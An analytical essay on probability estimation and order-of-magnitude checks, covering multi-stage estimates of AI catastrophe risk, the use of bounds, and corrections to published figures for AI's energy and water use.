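Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous" example was a post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had stated in a footnote to the original post that every probability assumed nothing earlier had gone wrong. For example, he gave a low chance that running a simulated person would be too expensive, since a world that could scan a frozen brain would probably have cheap computing. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying he had set a threshold before building the model and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

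Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he fixed in a later version. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and to grasp what that would mean, and he considers this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of freezing and storage, which had only about a 3% chance of going well by Kaufman's numbers. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also improve the odds at most of the later stages.

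Kaufman's best argument for the method is that companies use it all the time. A business that wants to know how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the share who get through each page and multiplies those shares. He says this does much better than guessing the overall rate. But companies have records of thousands of earlier visitors, and the share who go on from page three is a conditional probability, because only people who got through pages one and two are counted. Nobody has records like that for the steps to an AI catastrophe, or for cryonics.

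Some commenters also objected to the word "fallacy", because it encourages people to dismiss an estimate for having multiple stages instead of looking for a stage with the wrong probability. The chain rule is true, and some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith adds that merging the steps, or guessing the total directly, can hide how many things an outcome depends on. Direct guesses are also prone to the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. A suspiciously low product is therefore a reason to check the conditional probabilities, but it isn't evidence that the direct guess was better.

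### Ways to fail and ways to survive

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make catastrophe look unlikely or likely, depending on which outcome is divided into steps. Carlsmith's argument is *conjunctive*, since catastrophe requires every step to happen. In a *disjunctive* argument, any one of several events is enough to cause catastrophe. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, argued that survival should be the conjunctive outcome, and put the chance of catastrophe at 77% or more. Suppose that survival requires a reliable way to align AI, its adoption by every leading developer, a guarantee that it keeps working as systems improve, and enough security that nobody steals and misuses a system. If each requirement has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of survival is 41%.

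0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the chance of catastrophe is 59%

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* restated Carlsmith's 5% estimate as 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and found that far too confident.

But the disjunctive version has the same three weaknesses, and here they inflate the risk. Reluctance to assign high probabilities makes survival look less likely, and so does overlooking other ways to survive, such as powerful AI turning out to be much harder to build than expected. Solving one problem is also evidence that the next will be easier to solve. Ten separate routes to catastrophe, each given a 5% chance assuming none of the others has happened, produce a total risk of about 40%.

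1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

People's probability judgments also depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that *unpacking* an event, by listing particular ways it could happen, raises the probability people give it. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", even though the two descriptions mean the same. Unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the probability people give the event. The effect isn't universal, because listing unusual examples can lower a judgment instead. In arguments about AI, listing six steps that could fail partly unpacks the ways catastrophe could be avoided, which may lower people's estimates of the risk, while listing catastrophic scenarios may raise them.

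Estimating the same probability in both forms is therefore a useful check. Someone who gets 5% from steps to catastrophe and 41% from steps to survival has left 54% unassigned, and has to find out which of their conditional probabilities they don't believe. Carlsmith's "positive" versions couldn't reveal such a gap, because they flipped the same steps instead of asking what survival would require.

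### A five-stage estimate and its critics

The argument came up again over a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gave five ways things could turn out well and estimated the chance of each. The first two were a 10% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training would be enough to align them. If it wasn't, there was a 70% chance that better methods would work. Failing that, there was a 60% chance that a near miss would lead people to shut the dangerous systems down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI would be unable to defeat humanity.

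0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Bulldog called even this risk insane. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, on the grounds that he had explicitly estimated each probability assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought Silver's case was different, since a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, while misaligned AI would by no means guarantee that everyone dies.

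Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, answered that people can say "given the earlier stages" without really updating on them. Harms objected in particular to Bulldog's remark that taking an outside view of each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. As an example, Harms imagined someone splitting the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each. A 1% risk sounds modest for any one year, but the total chance of being killed comes to 63%. The example is good because the multiplication exaggerates the danger, even though Harms is very pessimistic.

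Two of the five stages have little effect on the total. The estimate would rise from 2.6% to 2.9% if superintelligence were certain to be built, or to 3.2% if the AI were certain to win. The total depends more on how much the failure of ordinary training should change the odds for the middle stages. If that failure showed that alignment is hard, and so cut the chance of better methods working from 70% to 30%, the total would be 6%. If the chance of a successful shutdown also fell from 60% to 30%, the total would be nearly 11%.

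0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 10.6%

Neither writer has evidence that could settle those two numbers, but Harms has a stronger case that the estimate omits other routes to disaster. The 2.6% leaves out disasters caused by people misusing AI, which Bulldog had put at 8%, about three times the risk from misalignment. Harms adds scenarios in which humans slowly lose influence, or in which one rogue system does great harm although most are aligned. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 2.6% as the total risk from AI.

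### Averages of uncertain products

The calculations so far multiply single numbers, but forecasters are unsure of each one. Sandberg and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. They gave each factor a range based on current science, including an extremely wide one for how often life begins. The mean was 27 million civilizations but the median was 0.32, and there was a 52% chance that the expected number was below one.

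In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applied the same method to Carlsmith's model. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, adapting the questions to ask about catastrophe given that advanced AI exists. A simulation then drew one respondent's answer at random for each question, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, although nearly all respondents had put the risk higher than that when asked directly.

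Bates's explanation is that low and high answers don't cancel out. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a last step at 100% can't bring the total back up. That is true of a typical product, but it isn't true of the average. If the factors are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain each factor is:

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 3% or 33%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%. Their median is 0.99%, but their mean is 3.24%, the product of the two 18% averages.

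Bates's results pass this test. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, commenters asked for the mean of the simulated products, which was 9.65%, and the product of the mean answers, which was 9.74%. The small difference probably comes from missing answers, so the simulation didn't lower the mean. The 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*, which averages the logarithms of the odds, so very small values pull it down a lot. When Bates removed the extreme answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

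Which average is right depends on the question. If we want to know whether the galaxy is empty of aliens, a single average is badly misleading, as the toy example showed. For an AI catastrophe, we want to estimate the probability itself. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 19%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, and that is the probability to use in setting a fair bet.

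Bates replied that the spread still matters because the best policy in a low-risk world may differ from the best policy in a high-risk one. That's fair, but the survey can't provide that spread because it mostly measured how much people disagree. As one commenter explained, one person may say 50% because they think the outcome is like a coin toss, and another because they think alignment is either very easy or very hard and don't know which. Their answers look the same in the data, although only the second person thinks we could be in either a low-risk or a high-risk world.

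Bates had also reported that the respondents were consistent, because their direct estimates centered on 23.2% and the group's typical answers to the six questions multiplied to 18.7%. But when a commenter asked for the product of each person's own answers, the typical value by Bates's measure was only 2.3%. The respondents seem to have believed the risk was about ten times what their own answers implied, which is the pattern Yudkowsky warned about. The survey doesn't show whether the direct estimates were too high or the answers to the six questions were too low.

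Drawing each answer separately also loses the correlation between one person's answers, a weakness Bates acknowledges. For the nine people in the earlier table, multiplying the average answers to the six questions gives 5.2%, the mean that independent draws would produce. Multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the nine products gives 11.5%.

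## What can an upper or lower bound prove?

Most of the estimates so far needed a best guess for each factor. A bound, like the ceiling on the number of postcards, needs only guesses that are certainly too high or certainly too low, which are much easier to make. If a claimed number is above such a ceiling, either the claim or one of the assumptions behind the ceiling is false.

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses bounds to decide which sources of a chemical are worth studying in detail. The most cautious bound in its *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992) combines the highest concentration and the highest intake with the lowest body weight. Suppose a town's water never contains more than 2 micrograms of a solvent per liter, nobody drinks more than 10 liters a day, and nobody weighs less than 10 kilograms. Then nobody's daily dose from drinking the water can exceed 2 micrograms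 per kilogram of body weight.

2 µg per liter × 10 liters ÷ 10 kg = 2 µg per kilogram of body weight per day

If the solvent is harmless below 500 micrograms per kilogram, the water needs no further study. But if harm starts at 1 microgram per kilogram, the calculation doesn't show whether the water is harmful, because it assumes that a 10-kilogram toddler drinks 10 liters a day, which no toddler does. EPA stresses that a bound can only rule a source out. It can't show that the source matters or be used as an estimate of anyone's real dose.

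Testing a claim that something is tiny requires low values, because the assumptions have to favor the claim. Suppose the water company announces that nobody takes in more than 0.001 micrograms per kilogram a day. If the lowest concentration anyone has measured is 0.5 micrograms per liter, a 100-kilogram resident who drinks a liter a day takes in at least 0.005 micrograms per kilogram, five times the company's maximum. The first calculation couldn't have tested this claim, because a dose of "at most 2 micrograms" could be any smaller amount.

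Generous assumptions multiply, as errors do. If an upper bound is the product of four factors, each set five times too high, it is 625 times the true value, and the check cannot rule out false claims between the two.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Some upper bounds come from physical law. Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information, about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A 20-watt device at that temperature can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, whatever its design.

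Real computers are far from the limit, though how far depends on the units. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one switch in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 3,500 times the limit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts sustained scientific computing about twelve orders of magnitude from the limit, but it measures the computing in floating-point operations and the limit in single bits, and one floating-point operation involves many bits.

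Landauer's limit also applies only to computations that lose information. Reversible computing in principle loses none, so the limit does not bound all computation.

Other ceilings come from accounting, since a part can't be larger than the whole. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warn of a "6.5-year countdown" to ecological collapse. They estimate that the Earth can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before warming rises by a further 0.3°C to reach 1.5°C, and they divide this by the 2.19 × 10²² joules of excess heat the Earth now gains each year. That excess comes from everything that warms the planet, mainly greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present, so the countdown would be almost the same without AI.

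Their faster scenario does depend on AI. In it, waste heat from computing helps use up the margin in four or five years. Even for five years, the extra heat would have to average

1.42 × 10²³ ÷ 5 − 2.19 × 10²² ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ joules a year

Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules of energy a year, and AI can't use more than that. For AI's direct heat to cause the claimed warming, world energy use would therefore have to grow more than tenfold almost at once. This rules out direct heat as the cause, but not the carbon dioxide from power plants that burn coal or gas to run the computers.

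A ceiling based on present resources, such as world energy use or the supply of chips, can rise as those resources grow. People can also wrongly treat a resource as fixed because they don't suspect there is more of it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and how well it conducts heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know that radioactive decay produces more heat inside the planet. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than 100 times his highest figure.

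A model can also include an upper bound without establishing its value. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, hardware and software efficiency grow more slowly as each approaches its limit, but users can enter their own beliefs about those limits.

### Karnofsky's growth argument

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used a bound to argue that the steady economic growth people are used to must be temporary. He assumed growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy about every 35 years, and continued it for 8,200 years.

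1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

For the upper bound, he estimated the number of atoms in our galaxy. He divided the highest estimate of the galaxy's mass he could find, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so this overestimates the number.

(4.5 × 10¹² × 2 × 10³⁰ kg) ÷ (1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms

The future economy would have to contain about six copies of today's world economy for every atom. The other assumptions are generous too. The world economy has been growing faster than 2%, and even at the speed of light nobody could reach more than a small part of the galaxy in 8,200 years. Because growth compounds, the exact ceiling hardly matters. A million times as many atoms would allow only another 700 years of growth.

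The doubtful step is the link between atoms and output. Some readers objected that people could value things more and more without using more matter. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepted that this was conceivable and asked what it would take. He imagined a "perfect year" in which every second was worth as much as the world economy's entire annual output today, and supposed that there were as many people as atoms in the galaxy, each having such a year. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that size in about 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to be 20 billion times better still.

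In this calculation, Karnofsky put the number of seconds in a year at about 3 × 10⁸, but it is about 3 × 10⁷. This tenfold error moves the date by only about 116 years, because 2% annual growth multiplies an economy by ten in that time.

Karnofsky adds that he never meant the argument as a mathematical proof, and it isn't one, since no physical law limits how much people can value an experience. He also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. This version is stricter because the limit is physical, but it rules out only endless growth in energy use, and an economy might grow without using more energy.

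The growth argument makes 10,000 more years of 2% growth very hard to believe, but it doesn't show when the growth will end, which could be next year or in several thousand years. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, describes a common reaction as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" That is a fair response to the bound alone, which puts no limit on growth in this century.

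The bound also doesn't show whether growth will speed up first. Karnofsky's main possibilities are stagnation, collapse, and an explosion in which growth accelerates, perhaps because of AI. An economy that doubled every year would hit the same ceiling within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20, so the bound allows both rates until then. Karnofsky doubts that a gradual slowdown is the most likely future. He bases this on a curve that David Roodman fitted to past growth for Open Philanthropy, which implies infinite growth this century if extended. Infinite growth would break the bound, so Karnofsky reads the curve as predicting the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits. The case for an explosion therefore depends on whether the curve has the right shape, which he notes is still debated.

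### Loose bounds and natural extinction

A correct bound can be far from the true value. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Readers can check both numbers by calculating how likely that survival would have been at each rate.

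(1 − 1/14,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000006; (1 − 1/87,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, which is unlikely but quite possible. Using the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues got an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

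The first figure is 62 times as high as the third, and the true risk could be far below all of them, so quoting the first as the actual risk could greatly overstate it. The bounds also apply only to natural causes. Surviving 200,000 years of asteroids and volcanoes is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

### Limits that people state from judgment

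Many upper and lower limits in public debate come from an expert naming the lowest and highest values that seem plausible, not from a calculation. Other people then treat those values as if they were bounds.

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, tested such ranges on advanced programming students. In two experiments, the students estimated how long they would take to complete software projects, both as a whole and split into subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell outside the range that the student had given a 98% chance of containing them. With accurate ranges, only about 2% would have.

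Splitting the projects into subtasks didn't fix the ranges, and neither did training in estimation or changing the wording and order of the questions. Splitting may still have helped with the estimates themselves, since Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports that it made them more accurate in one of the two experiments. A procedure that led students to set generous upper and lower limits did improve the ranges, but only modestly. In Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, the share of outcomes inside the students' 98% ranges rose from about 60% to about 70%.

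People also seem to pay little attention to the confidence level when they give a range. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken asked 105 students for the minimum and maximum effort a programming task would need, giving each of four groups a different confidence level (50%, 75%, 90% or 99%). The typical range was about equally wide in all four groups, although a 99% range should be nearly four times as wide as a 50% one.

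Reminding people of past errors doesn't necessarily make them set wide enough ranges. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked nine teams at a Norwegian company to recall how far similar projects had overrun, and then to give a range they were "almost sure" of. One team recalled that 80% of such projects had overrun by at least 25%, then set its maximum at 20% above its own estimate. One reason, according to a developer in another study, is that a very wide range would look like incompetence.

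Practice with quick feedback works better. In one experiment, 12 software professionals learned the true figure after each of 30 tasks, and the share of outcomes inside their 90% ranges rose from 64% on the first ten tasks to 81% on the last ten. Nobody gets such quick feedback on forecasts about AI in 2040. Falling outside an expert's "90% range" for such a question is therefore weaker evidence against a claim than the label implies, unless the expert can give the assumptions behind the limits.

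### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a carefully derived bound holds only if the derivation is right. Ord and colleagues applied this to very small probabilities. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound.

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then about one in a million.

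10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would still leave the total at about one in a million. To defend a figure near one in a billion, the report's supporters would need a separate argument showing that the catastrophe has at most a one-in-a-million chance of happening if their original argument is wrong.

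*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a spoken remark by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano that put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The number means very little as a statement of the actual risk, because nobody can be that sure they made no mistake.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and a paper can be flawed without being bad enough to retract. The mistake can be in the theory (as it was for Kelvin), the model, or the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA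 lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

A safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the chance of a disaster at no more than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound.

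The argument was flawed because it took the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their new bound, 10⁻¹² a year, was lower than the old one, so the old bound was correct even though the argument for it was flawed.

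The main difficulty with the formula is P(X given not A), which nobody knows how to estimate well. People who aren't worried can pick a value tiny enough to reproduce the report's answer, and people who are worried can pick a large one. One objection is that the formula would rule out any action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so, which makes *not* dropping it just as likely to destroy the world. Colliders differ because physicists had proposed specific ways they could cause a disaster.

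Adding a second, independent argument for safety helps much more than lowering the risk estimate in the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total estimated risk drops to about two in a billion.

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁹

Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in 2008. They argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But it is hard to guarantee that two arguments are independent. If both arguments in the example share an assumption with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the total goes back up to about one in ten million.

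This correction is negligible for most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would barely move Carlsmith's 5%. The correction matters a great deal for David Thorstad's 0.00002%. Unless he had already allowed for such an error, a one-in-a-thousand chance that his reasoning is flawed and Carlsmith's 5% is right instead would raise the total to about 0.005%, which is 250 times his figure.

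The same correction lowers claims of near-certainty. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of catastrophe because of an argument that has a 1% chance of being flawed, and would say 50% without that argument. They should be only about 99.5% sure, which makes the chance of survival about 50 times what they had claimed.

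## How do order-of-magnitude checks work on AI's energy and water use?

Claims about AI's energy and water use are a good test of these checks because companies have since published figures and one author has corrected hers in print.

### A thousandfold error about a town's water

In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the population of Cerrillos, about 88,000 people. In an endnote, she divided 5.33 billion liters a year, based on the 169 liters a second in Google's filing, by the 5,097,946 liters Cerrillos had supposedly used in 2019.

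In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) divided the town's figure by its population and by the number of days in a year.

5,097,946 liters ÷ 88,000 people ÷ 365 days ≈ 0.16 liters per person per day

Adults need to drink at least 2 liters of water a day, and the average Chilean buys about 180 liters a day from the water system. The town's figure was therefore about 1,000 times too low. A cubic meter is 1,000 liters, so Masley suspected that someone had confused the two units.

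Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake and traced it to a Chilean government document that labeled cubic meters as liters. The correct total is 5.1 billion liters, or about 159 liters per person per day, and the ratio is 1.045 instead of 1,045. Hao thanked Masley and agreed that checking the document's numbers would have prevented the error. Undark (2025) also reported the correction.

The remaining dispute is over a factor of about five, which a rough check can't settle. The 169 liters a second is the most Google would be allowed to draw. Masley notes that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, have a permit of the same size and used about 20% of it. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to lower it and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. In the new sentence, the data center "could use" more water than the town, which is true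 but describes the upper bound.

Hao corrected a second passage, which had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That range is for *withdrawal*, meaning all the water taken from a source, including what power plants return to it. Consumption counts only the water that evaporates or is otherwise lost. The study Hao had used estimated consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters and withdrawal at 4.2 to 6.6 billion. Dividing by population would not have caught this tenfold error, because both totals are plausible.

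### Three watt-hours or 0.3?

For a long time, the usual estimate of the energy used by one ChatGPT query was about 3 watt-hours (Wh), from a 2023 commentary by Alex de Vries in the journal *Joule*. In February 2025, *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated about 0.3 Wh. The calculation starts with the length of the answer in *tokens*, chunks of text averaging three quarters of a word. Producing a token takes about two floating-point operations for each active parameter, an adjustable number that the model uses for that token. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens and 100 billion active parameters.

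500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Epoch AI assumed it would reach only 10% of that, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and perhaps 70% of that on average.

1 second × 1,500 W × 0.7 = 1,050 joules ≈ 0.3 Wh

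| Input | de Vries, 2023 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens in the answer | 2,000 | 500 |
| Tokens in the question | 4,000 | negligible |
| Chip | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Power per chip | 800 W (the maximum) | 1,050 W (70% of the maximum) |

Answer length accounts for a factor of 4 and model size for a factor of 1.75, which together explain a sevenfold difference. The chips, the power and the longer question make up the rest. The answers in De Vries's estimate were about 1,500 words long, far more than people usually get from a chatbot.

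The weakest input is the guess that chips run at 10% of full speed. Epoch AI tested it against the prices that companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. At full speed, a million tokens would cost about 22 cents in chip rental, but the average price was $3.50. If providers make little profit, their chips run at about 6% of full speed, which is the same order of magnitude as the guess.

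Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025) that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what that included. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured Google's own servers and got 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant, including idle backup machines and cooling. When they counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centers, they got 0.10 Wh.

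De Vries's number may have been plausible when he published it. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Working backwards, Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, got about 9 Wh for 2024, although 0.24 Wh × 33 is closer to 8 Wh. Both figures put Google's typical prompt in 2024 above 3 Wh. Because energy use can change this much in a year, a figure for energy per query needs a date.

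### A bottle of water per email

Most estimates of water use also depend on energy figures, which researchers multiply by the liters of water used per kilowatt-hour. In The Markup's *The secret water footprint of AI technology* (2023), Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that ChatGPT used 500 milliliters of water for every 20 to 50 questions and answers, or 10 to 25 milliliters each. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, estimated that generating one 100-word email used 519 milliliters, a figure that Fortune and many others repeated.

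The Post assumed that the email took 140 Wh. Ren's method uses US averages of 0.55 liters of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling the data center and 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour for generating the electricity. At those rates, 140 Wh uses about 0.52 liters, which is close to the Post's number.

0.14 kWh × (0.55 + 3.142) liters per kWh ≈ 0.517 liters

About 85% of the bottle is therefore water that evaporates at power plants and from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. The rest of the claim depends on the 140 Wh, which is 35 times the 4 Wh that Ren used for an earlier model.

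The 140 Wh figure looks too high. Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way* that the servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so a whole server would take 50 seconds to use 140 Wh. In practice, each server handles many requests at once and answers them in a few seconds.

The second check uses prices. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, hauntsaninja (2025), a blogger who works at OpenAI, calculated that 140 Wh would cost 0.84 cents at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while OpenAI charged software developers 0.06 to 0.12 cents for an email of that length. The company would have been spending $7 to $14 on electricity for every dollar of sales. But these prices are for GPT-4o, and the Post's estimate was for GPT-4. According to hauntsaninja, the price of text of GPT-4's quality had fallen sixfold since 2023. At six times the higher price, the email would have cost 0.72 cents, only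 slightly less than the electricity. The price check is therefore much weaker for the original GPT-4 than for GPT-4o.

Masley also tried to reconstruct how Ren got 140 Wh. On a podcast, Ren had described scaling up from small open models to GPT-4's rumored 1.8 trillion parameters. Masley estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters would use about 5.1 Wh for an email of 150 words, and scaling that up by size gives

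5.1 Wh × (1,800 ÷ 70) ≈ 131 Wh

But GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of its parameters for each token, so the multiplier should have been 4 instead of 26. Masley lists other errors and concludes that the figure was 50 to 250 times too high. The reconstruction fits the numbers, but Ren hasn't confirmed it. Ren has since agreed that the 2024 estimate is out of date and now puts an average query at about 15 milliliters of water, including the water power plants use. By the same conversion, that is about 4 Wh, more than ten times what the companies report.

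The claim about ChatGPT and the flight from New York to Paris has the same problem. If one passenger's share of the flight is half a tonne of carbon dioxide, each of the 3,650 uses would have to emit 137 grams. Even if all the electricity came from coal, which emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, each use would have to consume 137 Wh, and with cleaner electricity it would have to consume more.

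Scaling up a bad number can also make it look more important without adding evidence. Futurism reported that if one in ten working Americans sent one such email a week, ChatGPT would use 435 million liters of water a year. The multiplication is correct, but the total comes to 27 liters a year for each person sending the emails, less than a sixth of what the average Chilean uses in a day. Even if each email did use a bottle of water, the emails would be a small part of anyone's water use.

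Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters per prompt, about five drops, understates water use because it counts only cooling water. PC Gamer's *They’re just hiding the critical information* reported that Ren and other experts disputed the figure. Adding the water used by power plants, at the US average of 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour, brings the total to about 1 milliliter, or 20 drops. That is about four times Google's figure but only about 1/500 of a bottle.

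### How a correct small figure misleads

Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by the number of prompts would underestimate Gemini's total energy use, because the total depends on the mean. Google chose the median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh and the other uses 150 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is about 1.7 Wh.

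Such heavy tasks are now common. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment.

| Task | Typical energy, Wh | Range, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length first | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

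The reasoning figure comes almost entirely from one modeling study, but a 2026 Microsoft Research study gave a similar 3.9 Wh for long answers, according to a summary by the company IntuitionLabs. The evidence on agents is much weaker. Bahi's last two rows are based on two people's usage logs and on estimated, not measured, energy per token. One of those estimates, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, would put Epoch AI's 500-token answer at about 1 Wh, three times Epoch AI's own figure. The agent numbers may also be roughly three times too high, unless coding agents run on much larger models.

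*When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites a measurement by Panigrahy and Tyagi in which agents used about four times as much energy per successful goal as a single call to a model. This is compatible with Bahi's finding that an agent task uses 440 times as much energy as a chat answer, because Panigrahy and Tyagi compared two ways of doing the same job, while Bahi compared a long job with a short question.

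It is quite plausible that an agent uses 140 Wh in an hour of programming, though that figure was wrong for a 100-word email in 2024. Someone who learned from the bottle story that 140 Wh is absurd might therefore reject a true claim about agents. A full day of such work uses 2,150 Wh, about 7% of an average American household's daily electricity use.

### What the totals add

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT was giving a billion answers a day. Producing that many answers uses very little electricity compared with what a power grid supplies.

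10⁹ × 0.34 Wh × 365 ≈ 0.12 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year

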